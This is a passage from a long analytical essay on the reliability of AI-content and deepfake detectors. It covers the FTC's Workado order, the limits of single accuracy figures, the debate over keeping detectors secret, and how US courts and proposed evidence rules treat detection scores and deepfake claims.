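The FTC itself wrongly described 53 per cent as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content when it announced the settlement. The complaint gives that figure as the share of AI texts the tool caught. A coin toss would also catch about half of the AI texts, but it would wrongly flag half of the human ones, while the tool wrongly flagged roughly 4 per cent.

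### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, forbids Workado to make or repeat claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The order covers images as well as text and lasts for 20 years. Workado, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, also had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

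Workado must keep the test data behind any claim, and records of where the data came from and how many files of each kind it contained. It must also keep records of why it thought the data matched customers' use and what it did to prevent overlap between training and test files, along with any tables of correct and incorrect results. For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must keep any evidence that contradicts the claim, including customer complaints. An outsider could use these records to calculate a likelihood ratio, but Workado doesn't have to show them to anyone except the FTC.

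The FTC's earlier *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include this duty, although its first provision still refers to one by title. The FTC told commenters that it was issuing the order without modifications, so the omission may be a drafting error.

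EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, supported the order but also wanted Workado to submit its detector for independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for the same, and for efficacy figures on Workado's website. The FTC declined these requests because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

The order does not stop Workado from selling a poor detector. About three weeks after the FTC issued it, Lin and colleagues tested an image detector from BrandWell, the name of one of Workado's websites. The detector correctly classified about 59 per cent of the political images it accepted for analysis. It caught about 68 per cent of the fakes, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 41 per cent of the authentic images. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio below 1.7.

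### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all files that a detector labels correctly. If s is the share of synthetic files in the test, then

accuracy = s × detection rate + (1 − s) × (1 − false-positive rate)

The result can change greatly with s, even for the same detector. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, 79 of the 100 images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored 79 per cent. The open-source detector dima806 caught every fake but wrongly flagged 19 of the 21 authentic images, and scored 81 per cent. Sightengine wrongly flagged no authentic images but scored only 41 per cent. The table applies the same error rates to other mixes of fake and authentic images.

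| Share of fakes in the test | Program that always answers "fake" | dima806 | Sightengine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 per cent | 79 per cent | 81 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 55 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 99 per cent |

A program that always answered "authentic" would also score 99 per cent in the last row.

Deshmukh and colleagues rank detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a detector that always gives the same answer. dima806 still scores slightly higher than Sightengine on this measure, 0.28 to 0.26, although a flag from dima806 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Someone weighing a flag needs the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately.

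Most of Lin and colleagues' images were also fake, and only four of the nine commercial tools beat a program that labeled every image fake. None of the three tools they tested on video beat a program that labeled every video fake.

The threshold also affects accuracy. In Deshmukh and colleagues' test, the detector TruthScan scored a fake higher than an authentic picture about 92 per cent of the time. But its accuracy was 49 per cent, because most of the fakes scored below the 50 per cent threshold. A company that chooses the threshold after seeing its test results can advertise a higher accuracy than customers will get on their own files.

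An accuracy figure also depends on which generators made the fakes and where the files came from. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collected fakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy on them. Four of the tools that Lin and colleagues tested scored below 65 per cent, although they point out that several companies claimed more than 98 or 99 per cent.

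Each company also measures accuracy against its own definition of a fake. ScamAI flags real photographs with AI filters, while F-Secure does not classify social media filters as deepfakes. The two could therefore disagree about the same retouched portrait, and each could count its own answer as correct. Workado advertised that its detector would flag human writing if it sounded "robotic", a standard under which wrongly flagging a human writer would count as a success.

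### What image-detector companies disclose

Blachez and colleagues recorded what five companies said about their image detectors in May 2026.

| Company | Claim | Stated basis or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | "95.3% detection accuracy" | Varies with the type of media and attack |
| AI or Not | 98.9 per cent accuracy | Its own evaluation on public academic data |
| Sightengine | Highest accuracy for AI-generated media | A study by two American universities |
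| Hive | Better than competing models and human experts | An independent study from 2024 |
| ZeroGPT | No percentage for images | Says the tool helps users make informed decisions |

ScamAI's figure is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's test, in which the company's detector wrongly flagged 40 per cent of authentic war images. A detector with that false-positive rate can be at most 80 per cent accurate on equal numbers of real and fake images, even if it catches every fake. At 16 per cent, the lowest false-positive rate that fits NewsGuard's result, the maximum is 92 per cent. ScamAI may have tested mostly fakes, easier photographs or a better version of the product. "Detection accuracy" might also mean the share of fakes the detector catches, in which case the figure would not account for false positives.

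ScamAI's research page also reports a gap of more than 30 points between academic and real-world tests of how well detectors rank fakes above authentic files. The gap may not apply to ScamAI's own product, but it is a good reason to ask what kind of test produced the 95.3 per cent figure.

AI or Not's *AI Image Detector API* advertises 98.9 per cent accuracy but does not name the data sets or give the detector's version, the threshold, the test date or the false-positive rate. At that accuracy, the detector mislabelled 1.1 per cent of all the files. If half of the files were authentic and every error was a false positive, the false-positive rate was 2.2 per cent and a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 45. If only a tenth were authentic and every error was again a false positive, the rate could have been 11 per cent and the ratio about 9. If every error was a missed fake, there were no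 false positives. Lin and colleagues measured AI or Not's accuracy at 89 per cent on political images and 75 per cent on political videos.

Sightengine and Hive cite outside studies, which are better evidence than a company's own test if the studies cover the product now on sale. A 2024 study did not test the version of Hive that scored the Netanyahu video in 2026 if Hive changed its model in between.

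Some companies disclose more. Copyleaks (2026) names the version of its image detector, V1.1, gives the test date, and says that two departments evaluated it separately on their own data. Separate departments can catch each other's mistakes, but both work for Copyleaks and could share its assumptions about what customers upload.

The University at Buffalo's DeepFake-o-Meter goes further by letting users choose among several detection algorithms after comparing their accuracy, speed and other details, according to the university's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024). Users at least know which algorithm produced a result, though its listed accuracy still depends on the files used to test it.

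Companies can also warn users about conditions that cause errors. F-Secure says that compressed files and screen captures from videos may cause false positives. In *What are false positives/negatives?*, Finn says that the number of false positives from Reality Defender's tools depends on the test, and that the company's audio models work best on studio-quality English in American and British accents. An editor checking a phone recording in Persian would learn more from that warning than from an overall accuracy figure.

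### The argument over secrecy

A company has two main reasons to keep a detector's model and training data secret. Competitors could copy work that was expensive to produce, and people who make fakes could use the model to find changes that let their fakes escape detection. Hashmi and colleagues showed that the second danger is real by using full access to twenty research detectors to defeat all of them.

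But people can evade a detector without knowing how it works. They can keep revising and resubmitting a file until it passes. Programs that disguise AI text already defeat closed commercial detectors. Secrecy makes evasion slower and more expensive, which may be enough to stop a casual cheat but not a government propaganda office.

Critics such as the WITNESS researchers, writing for GIJN, object that outsiders know too little about most detectors to judge their results. Outsiders also cannot find out why a result was wrong. No one has explained why Hive's detector flagged the Netanyahu video, so no one can tell how many similar videos it would flag.

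Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a result, because a company can replace the model without telling anyone. AI or Not says it updates its models frequently to keep up with new generators and evasion methods. These updates can improve detection, but they can also leave an accused photographer with a screenshot from a model that no longer exists. Lin and colleagues ran their commercial tests within about two weeks to limit the effect of version changes.

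A company could publish much of what critics want to know, including a detector's version number, its false-positive rate and the kinds of authentic files in the test, without revealing how to disguise a fake. Detection rates for individual generators are more sensitive, because a forger could choose the generator that the detector misses most often. The company could give those rates privately to independent testers and publish an average.

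The Workado case also weakens the argument about competitors. Workado had no secret method to protect, because anyone could download the same model for free. The FTC could use the students' figures against Workado's claim because the students had been open about their tests.

### DNA software in American courts

American courts have considered similar arguments about secret software that analyses DNA. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people, too little or too mixed for an analyst to separate by eye. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate how many times more probable the mixture is if a suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. This is a likelihood ratio, the same measure used here for detectors.

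In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the DNA software STRmix had given a ratio of 49 million for a man accused of illegally possessing a gun. The trial judge excluded the result, mainly because of doubts about whether the police laboratory had tested the software on small enough traces of DNA. Duke Law's *amicus brief in gissander* (2020) reports that a group of legal scholars submitted arguments about testing and peer review to the appeals court.

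The appeals court reversed the exclusion. It cited more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, including a study in which STRmix wrongly implicated about 1 per cent of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a DNA mixture. Most of those errors came with low likelihood ratios. The police laboratory had also tested its own copy of the software on harder mixtures than the one in the case, including some in which one person's share of the DNA was as low as 3.2 per cent. The smallest share on the gun was 7 per cent.

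The defence in *Gissantaner* did not complain on appeal about its access to the source code, so the court did not have to decide whether a company may withhold it. That question was central to *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), in which TrueAllele had produced a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The Third Circuit held that the result was admissible under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, without disclosure of the source code.

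The defence did receive the algorithm that the code carries out, a log of changes and bug fixes, and a chance to use a computer running TrueAllele with the DNA profiles in the case and about 27,000 others. The government presented 42 validation studies, and its expert cited a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent from one study. The software's maker had also run the same profiles through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar ratios. By contrast, NewsGuard's five image detectors disagreed on 35 of 45 images.

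Serious objections to relying on this evidence remain. Only eight of the 42 studies had been peer reviewed, and the government's expert, who founded the company, had helped write seven of those eight. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, found too little public data for an independent assessment of such software. That year another appeals court faulted a trial judge for not holding a reliability hearing on STRmix, though its decision did not set a precedent.

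The defence in *Anderson* also argued that software typically contains about six errors per thousand lines of code. One of its experts had examined TrueAllele's code under court restrictions in an earlier case, but did not identify a fault that would have changed the result in this one. This is some evidence that the code was sound, though the expert had wanted more access than the court allowed.

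The government's expert estimated the chance of error at this ratio to be about one in 146 trillion. Nobody can check such a rate by counting mistakes, because there aren't enough people to test. The estimate depends on the program's mathematical model being right even for extremely rare matches, much as a detector's score of 99.9 per cent depends on good calibration at the top of its range.

### Can testing replace disclosure?

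Testing can reveal a lot about a detector whose code is secret. Nakajima and Mizuno measured Pangram's false-positive rate on 5,000 old abstracts without access to the model, and Lead Stories found the fault in Gemini's watermark check by changing the order of files in a chat. Such tests are better than source code for estimating the average weight of a flag, because even an expert who had read all of a detector's code could not predict how often it would flag war photographs.

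Testing is less useful for explaining a single error. A tester can change one feature of a file at a time, such as its compression or background blur, but may not think to change the one that caused the error. Access to the model would help, but detectors learn so many small patterns that even their developers may not find a clear cause.

Testers also need permission to upload enough files and must know which version they are testing. The defence in *Anderson* had the software and a record of its changes, while someone accused on the basis of a screenshot usually has neither. A court's decision to accept secret code in DNA-analysis software after such extensive disclosure is therefore a poor precedent for trusting a detector known only from its advertised accuracy.

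Even thorough testing of a detector goes out of date faster than testing of DNA software, because companies release new image generators every few months, while the biology of a DNA sample does not change from year to year. For 37 per cent of the recent AI images that Yu and colleagues collected, at least three quarters of the detectors they evaluated classified the image as real.

False-positive rates may stay useful for longer, because authentic files change more slowly than fakes, but each update to the detector can change the rate. Without updates, the known rate remains useful while the detector misses more new fakes. An update may catch those fakes, but the company then has to measure false positives again. It could do this by running the same authentic files through every new version. If about 370 files produced no false positives, the upper limit on the rate would be 1 per cent for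 files of that kind. The company could publish this result without revealing anything about how the model works.

Forgers can also keep altering a fake picture and running it through a public detector, then post only a version that passes. A criminal suspect might wear gloves or wipe a gun, but cannot keep altering the DNA on a police swab and rerunning it through TrueAllele until the ratio falls. A detection rate measured on ordinary fakes will overstate how often a detector catches fakes that forgers have tested this way, and a pass will be weaker evidence of authenticity.

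## US courts and the rules of evidence

A litigant might use a detection score in an American court to argue that the other side's recording is fake, or to prove that someone used AI, as a publisher might in a dispute with a novelist. Two of the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most, and they set very different standards. Rule 901 governs the disputed recording, while Rule 702 governs expert evidence about it, including a detector's result. Many states have similar rules.

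### Authentication under Rule 901

The party who offers a recording or document has to authenticate it. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. It is usually enough for one witness who was there to say that a video shows what happened. The jury then sees the video and decides whether to believe it.

An opponent's detection score will rarely keep an item out of evidence at this stage. Suppose the café video of Netanyahu were offered as evidence in an American trial, and a waiter testified that the visit took place as the video shows. A reasonable jury could believe the waiter, so the judge would admit the video despite Hive's score of 96.9 per cent. The jury should hear about the score only if it passes the stricter test for expert evidence, and might then give the video less weight.

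### Expert evidence under Rule 702

Rule 702 requires a party who calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested questions that judges could ask about a method. The table applies these questions to Hive's detector, which has more published evidence in its favour than the other four detectors NewsGuard tested.

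| Daubert question | In the detector's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Outsiders have run it on files of known origin | Few of those files resembled wartime phone video |
| Have other specialists reviewed it? | Researchers have published test results | The model is secret and may change between tests |
| What is its error rate? | 5 false positives on 718 authentic images | 3 false positives on 32 authentic political videos |
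| Do standards control its use? | Hive recommends a threshold of 0.9 | Users test screenshots and cropped copies, and some use other thresholds |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Fact-checkers and raters such as NewsGuard use it | Five detectors disagreed on 35 of NewsGuard's 45 images |

Judges weigh the answers together, so a method can pass without a good answer to every question. For a detector, the error rate matters most. Hive wrongly flagged three of 32 authentic videos, which is consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from 2 to 25 per cent. An expert who relied on Hive to call the café video fake could not tell the court even roughly how often it flags authentic videos.

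Pangram would do much better on an English scientific abstract, because it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 such abstracts. The expert would still have to show that the same version produced the score in the case and that the disputed text resembled those abstracts. Courts in some states, including New York, mainly ask whether specialists generally accept a method, and image detectors that so often contradict one another would have difficulty meeting that test.

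A screenshot of a score is weaker still if there is no expert to answer questions about it. The law professor Daniel Capra reproduces an article on this problem in a 2026 memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules. According to the article, tools may rate a video 86 per cent likely to be fake without accounting for whether compression, later processing or uneven lighting contributed to the result. A human examiner can say which innocent explanations they considered and why they rejected them.

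### The Mendones videos

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes and dismissed their lawsuit as a sanction. Two of the exhibits were videos that appeared to show a person named Geri Haas speaking.

According to the long extract in Capra's memo, the judge relied on what could be seen and heard. The extract mentions no detector. A third video of Haas showed someone with a very different accent, speech rhythm and gestures. The people in the disputed videos spoke in a monotone, used odd words and did not pause where a speaker normally would, and their mouths did not match the sound. A picture supposedly from a Ring security camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

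The comparison with the third video is the strongest of these grounds because it tested the disputed videos against a known example of the same person. A flat voice or a strange pause is much weaker evidence, because people can speak stiffly on camera. The coloured figure is good evidence that someone altered the picture, but ordinary editing software could have produced it too.

The judge was also suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and expertise to analyse them. A detector might have helped more with those exhibits than with the obvious fakes. Someone who has submitted two fakes is more likely than other litigants to have submitted a third. If this puts the probability that another exhibit is fake at 30 per cent, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it to 81 per cent. That would be a good reason to order the plaintiffs to hand over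 the original file and the device that recorded it.

Capra calls the Haas videos some of the worst deepfakes ever made. A better fake would have given the judge much less to notice, so the ruling is poor evidence that judges can recognise fakes by eye.

### How other courts have handled deepfake claims

Capra's memo describes six more recent cases in which someone alleged a deepfake. In his summaries, no judge decided the matter based on a detection score. The judges relied on witnesses, declarations from the people who kept the files, and their own viewing, and they disagreed about how much proof to require.

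New York's highest court was the most demanding. *Matter of M.S.* (2026) concerned videos that seemed to show an adult having sex with a child. The court held, four to three, that the evidence did not properly authenticate them. The majority noted that someone who had held the videos was technically skilled. It also gave little weight to the furniture and rooms matching the real home, because people who make deepfakes often start with footage of a real place.

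The majority was right about the room, but weak evidence that a video is authentic isn't evidence that it is fake, and most people with technical skills never forge a video. Two dissenting judges objected that a party could now raise the possibility of a deepfake without offering any evidence and force the other side to disprove it.

A federal court in Virginia required much less in *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026). The defendant said a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Such recognition satisfies Rule 901 and helps to rule out an impostor with a different voice, but it does little to separate a real recording from a good voice clone, which would fool the witness too.

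In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over an encounter with casino security alleged that someone had inserted words he never said into police and surveillance footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. The police systems administrator stated that the department could not add sound or pictures to its recordings, and the casino's owner submitted a forensic analyst's report. The judge also watched the footage and found no sign of alteration. The plaintiff offered no rebuttal evidence and lost on that issue. The analyst vouched for the files "to a high degree of professional certainty", which gives no error rate. A court that demands an error rate from an AI detector should ask human examiners for one too.

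Other courts have dismissed such claims more quickly. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court called the suggestion that a video of sexual abuse was a deepfake bare conjecture. In Ontario, the judge in *R. v. Medow* (2025) accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the case and new guidance for Canadian judges, which advises them to decide deepfake claims from the rest of the evidence, neither accepting a claim just because the technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration.

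Courts also review decisions that other institutions have based on a score. In 2026 a New York court reviewed Adelphi University's misconduct finding against a student, which relied on a text detector. In such a case, New York judges ask whether the university followed its own procedures and had a rational basis for its decision, rather than deciding afresh whether AI wrote the essay. A university can lose because it ignored a student's drafts or denied an appeal, even if the detector was right, and can win when the detector was wrong, so either result is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy.

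### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to testimony from an expert witness. It does not clearly apply when a party submits a program's output without an expert, or calls only the person who uploaded the file. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's concern that unreliable output could reach a jury this way. The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposed Rule 707 in 2025 to close the gap. Under the proposal, AI output that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it would have to meet the same tests as expert testimony.

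A detection score fits this description well. A forensic analyst who says a video is probably synthetic is giving an expert opinion. A percentage from a website amounts to the same opinion, but there is no witness to cross-examine.

The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Critics thought the draft's term for the evidence it covered, "machine-generated", was too broad. They disagreed over whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert.

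In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. In ordinary cases, an expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that found a low error rate. The committee had considered requiring an expert in every case, but preferred to allow an exception for systems that testing had shown to be reliable.

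A note attached to the draft tells judges what to consider, and most of it bears directly on detectors:

- whether the training data represent the kind of material in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
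- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works.

A printout of Hive's café score would probably be inadmissible, because no published test covers similar video and the company may have changed the model since. The opponent's access to the system is a smaller problem, because they could pay to run other files through it. The note adds that a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies establish a low error rate. That exception favours companies that let outsiders test their products.

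The dispute over Rule 707 is partly about whether it would let in more bad evidence or less. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text published in 2025 would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, because a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to leave the expert out. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The May redraft partly addresses the foundation's concern by normally requiring an expert.

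The Department of Justice would prefer no rule. Its representative told the committee that judges can already require an expert, and that parties have not yet started offering AI evidence without one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders are already seeing such evidence. Her example was an AI tool's analysis of patterns and relationships in phone data, as opposed to a plain copy of the phone's contents. She also wrote in a letter that trial judges often settle these questions without a written opinion. If so, a shortage of published rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

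The committee did not send the redraft forward. Its members agreed unanimously to discuss it with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has also drafted a rule for the disputed recordings themselves. Draft Rule 901(c) would apply when a party alleges that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part. That party would first have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". The judge would then admit the item only if the party offering it proved that it was more likely than not authentic.

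The draft's main innovation is that the proponent would have to persuade the judge that an item is authentic, whereas under Rule 901 the judge asks only whether a jury could find it authentic. The note to the draft says that testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video would not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is real. Under the draft, the recording in *Burnley* might therefore have needed more support if the defendant had first produced some evidence of fabrication.

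The opponent's burden protects genuine recordings from unsupported accusations. Under this draft, the objection in *Amyda* would still have failed, and the dissenting judges in *Matter of M.S.* would have had the rule they wanted. The note also cites existing limits on vague attacks. One federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Another court overturned a judgment because a lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". A screenshot of a detector's result could give a lawyer an apparent basis for the same argument.

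How much evidence the opponent needs is unclear. Under the note, the opponent must offer enough information for a reasonable person to find fabrication. Furman suggested at the May meeting that a defendant might meet the requirement fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient. Draft Rule 901(c) adds to the uncertainty because it uses nearly the same words as "proof sufficient to support a finding," a phrase the committee called confusing and problematic and voted to remove in a separate proposal to amend Rule 104.

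### Whether a detection score should be enough

The opponent's burden can be stated in numbers. To find fabrication, a reasonable person would have to think it more likely than not, which means a probability above 50 per cent. If p is the probability before anyone sees the score, a flag reaches 50 per cent only if its likelihood ratio is at least

(1 − p) ÷ p

The table compares this requirement with three flags. The ratios for ScamAI (2) and AI or Not (15) come from NewsGuard's small test of altered war images, and the ratio of 47.5 is for the hypothetical detector introduced at the start.

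| Probability of fabrication before the score | Ratio needed to reach 50 per cent | After a flag with a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 15 | After a ratio of 47.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 999 | 0.2 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 99 | 2 per cent | 13 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 18 per cent | 63 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 2.3 | 46 per cent | 87 per cent | 95 per cent |

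None of the three flags would be enough for an exhibit with nothing suspicious about it. If an exhibit appeared late, came from someone with a motive to fake it and had no original file, a starting probability of 10 or 30 per cent might be reasonable, and a flag from a decent detector would then meet the draft's standard. Most of the evidence of fakery in that case would come from the suspicious circumstances, which the opponent would have to prove anyway.

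The table also shows how an item could trigger an inquiry and still be admissible, because reasonable people can start from different probabilities of fabrication. Given a flag with a likelihood ratio of 47.5, someone who started at 10 per cent would find fabrication, while a judge who started at 1 per cent would still think the item about twice as likely to be authentic as fake. To trigger the inquiry, the opponent needs to show only that a reasonable person could find fabrication. The judge then decides on all the evidence, including whatever the proponent adds.

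These figures assume that the opponent chose one detector in advance and reported the result, which the draft does not require. The opponent must give notice of the evidence of fabrication, but need not disclose the detectors that did not flag the file. If a flag from any commercial detector were enough, an opponent who ran all five detectors in NewsGuard's test could have forced the other side to prove the authenticity of about half of the genuine photographs.

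Even an honest lawyer with a good detector would set off many unnecessary inquiries in a case with a lot of pictures. Suppose a lawsuit involves 40 authentic photographs and the opponent tests each with a detector that has a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

With five such detectors, the chance is about 98 per cent.

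Whoever offered the evidence would have to pay for these inquiries. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented the Department of Justice at the committee's meeting, feared that the rule would encourage deepfake claims and make the government hire experts routinely. The government can afford experts, but many people cannot. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, the National Center for State Courts warns that requiring a forensic investigation of every disputed voicemail or screenshot could severely slow the courts and put people who cannot pay for experts at a disadvantage. For example, a landlord who spent a few dollars on a detector could prevent a tenant from using a genuine recording of the landlord's threat.

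The tenant might not need an expert, however. If a flag had raised the probability of fabrication to 84 per cent, evidence that is ten times as likely if the recording is real as if it is fake would lower it to 35 per cent, and the judge could admit the recording. Such evidence might come from the phone that made the recording. In an article that Capra reproduces, the forensic examiner Lars Daniel explains that a genuine photograph is usually stored on the device among thousands of others, with matching timestamps, locations and file names. A threatening message that appears in a screenshot but not in the phone's message database or backups is suspicious. Daniel concedes that this method has gaps too, since someone can photograph a fake on a screen and produce a new picture that looks genuine.

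There is a serious argument for accepting scores despite these problems. A person falsely incriminated by a deepfake may have no other evidence, especially if the other side controls the original file. Shapiro herself asked how an opponent could ever show fabrication if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested checking where on a device the item came from or whether it fits among genuine files, but the victim of a fake may have access to neither. And if an interested party's sworn denial is enough, as Furman thought possible, it would be odd to reject a score from a tool with published error rates.

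A screenshot of a percentage should not be enough, because the judge cannot tell whether the score's likelihood ratio is 1 or 1,000, or how many other tools did not flag the same file. A result could reasonably count if the party challenging the item names the detector and version, discloses every test, and gives the false-positive rate on similar material. It should count for more when something unrelated to the detector also makes the item suspicious.

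The redrafted Rule 707 covers AI evidence "presented at trial", and under Rule 104(a) a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible is not bound by most evidence rules. A score too unreliable for the jury could therefore still help persuade the judge to start an inquiry or to exclude a recording entirely. Neither draft includes guidance on how judges should treat a score in that situation.

### Arguments for acting now and for waiting

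The main argument for waiting is that few judges have encountered the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges. About 45 per cent responded, and only 15 of the 931 respondents (1.6 per cent) had faced a deepfake challenge. Several committee members also thought that judges could handle fakes as they have long handled forged signatures and edited photographs, and noted that anyone who presents a fabricated recording commits a crime.

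The survey counts only challenges to evidence, so a judge would have answered "no" if a deepfake was good enough that nobody objected to it. One response described fabricated audiovisual evidence that had led to a person's indictment. The deception came up in court only when the person responsible was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, traced the case to Texas, where a confidential informant had supplied the material. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication, and nobody has established that generative AI was involved. The case shows that fabricated recordings can get past prosecutors, but it is only indirect evidence about deepfakes.

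Those who want to act now stress how slowly the rules change. Furman told the committee that even if it had published Draft Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028. He also thought deepfakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and especially persuasive to jurors. Capra pointed to the disagreement among courts, arguing that *Matter of M.S.* and *Burnley* would both have come out differently under the draft because one court demanded too much and the other too little.

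The survey also gives this side some support. Among judges who had not yet faced a deepfake challenge, 82 per cent said they would require some initial showing before considering one, as the draft rule does. This suggests that most judges would require a showing even without a rule. It would be harder for them to adopt the rest of the draft on their own, because existing law admits an item under the weaker standard even when the opponent has good evidence that it was fabricated. A narrow majority of the same group favoured amending the rules.

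The law professor Edward Cheng has made a more fundamental argument against a new rule. He expects that if fakes become common, jurors will change their prior odds and trust all recordings less. A video's credibility will then depend on the witness who presents it. Capra replied that jurors may believe many fakes before they adjust, and that a single base rate would apply equally to real and fabricated videos. Capra's reply is sound, because a juror who correctly thinks that one video in ten is fake still needs evidence about the particular video in the case.

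It is less clear that moving the decision from jurors to judges would help. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the rules depend on the unstated premise that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least know when they cannot. Capra expects judges to improve because they will see many such disputes. But people improve by learning which of their answers were wrong, and a judge who admits a convincing fake may never learn that it was fake.

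Judges can use some proposals now, without a new rule. *Deepfakes in Court* recommends that judges hold a hearing on disputed items well before trial and exclude an item if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence, which Rule 403 already permits. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published bench cards, which are short lists of questions for judges to use in court. According to Thomson Reuters, these include questions about an item's source, who has held it and whether anyone could have altered it. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) also offers practical steps for judges and lawyers. None of these proposals raises the standard of proof for a recording that the opponent has shown good reason to doubt.

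### The October 2026 symposium

In May the committee decided to publish neither draft and to hold a conference first. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, a law firm's summary, notes that the committee had by then studied deepfakes at six meetings. One panel of AI experts was to discuss the technology and the definitions, and another of civil and criminal lawyers was to describe what they encounter in court. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, from LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, the October symposium was meant to decide whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable as technology changes.

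IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported on 16 October that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for American courts. Both companies make image generators and know the weaknesses of detection well. Their warning supports a stricter standard of authenticity, but it also weakens the case for letting a commercial detector's score trigger that standard. The warning is too pessimistic about some material, such as the wholly generated images on which Hive did well in Ali's test.

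Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the project has stalled over the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. Neither draft is in force, so federal judges must still assess detector scores under the existing rules. Those rules set a demanding test for an expert who relies on a score, but no clear test for a party who submits the printout without an expert.

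## What a sound standard would require

Outside the courts, there is no common standard for detection scores among editors, platforms and publishers. People who have thought about one disagree over whether a score should count as evidence at all.

### Three views of what a score may do

The clearest advocate of keeping scores out of verdicts is Magnet Forensics, a company that sells a rival product and limits its argument to courts. *The “deepfake detector” paradigm shift*, a page by the company, argues that detectors "cannot provide demonstrably reliable, court-admissible outputs". It says they are inaccurate on real-world files, overlook ordinary editing, contradict one another, work in ways that lawyers cannot explain, and often return "undetermined". Most of these objections are fair, but the last is not, because "undetermined" is the right result when a file cannot support any other.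 The company's own product, Magnet Verify, examines a file's structure for signs of its origin, but the page gives no error rate for it.

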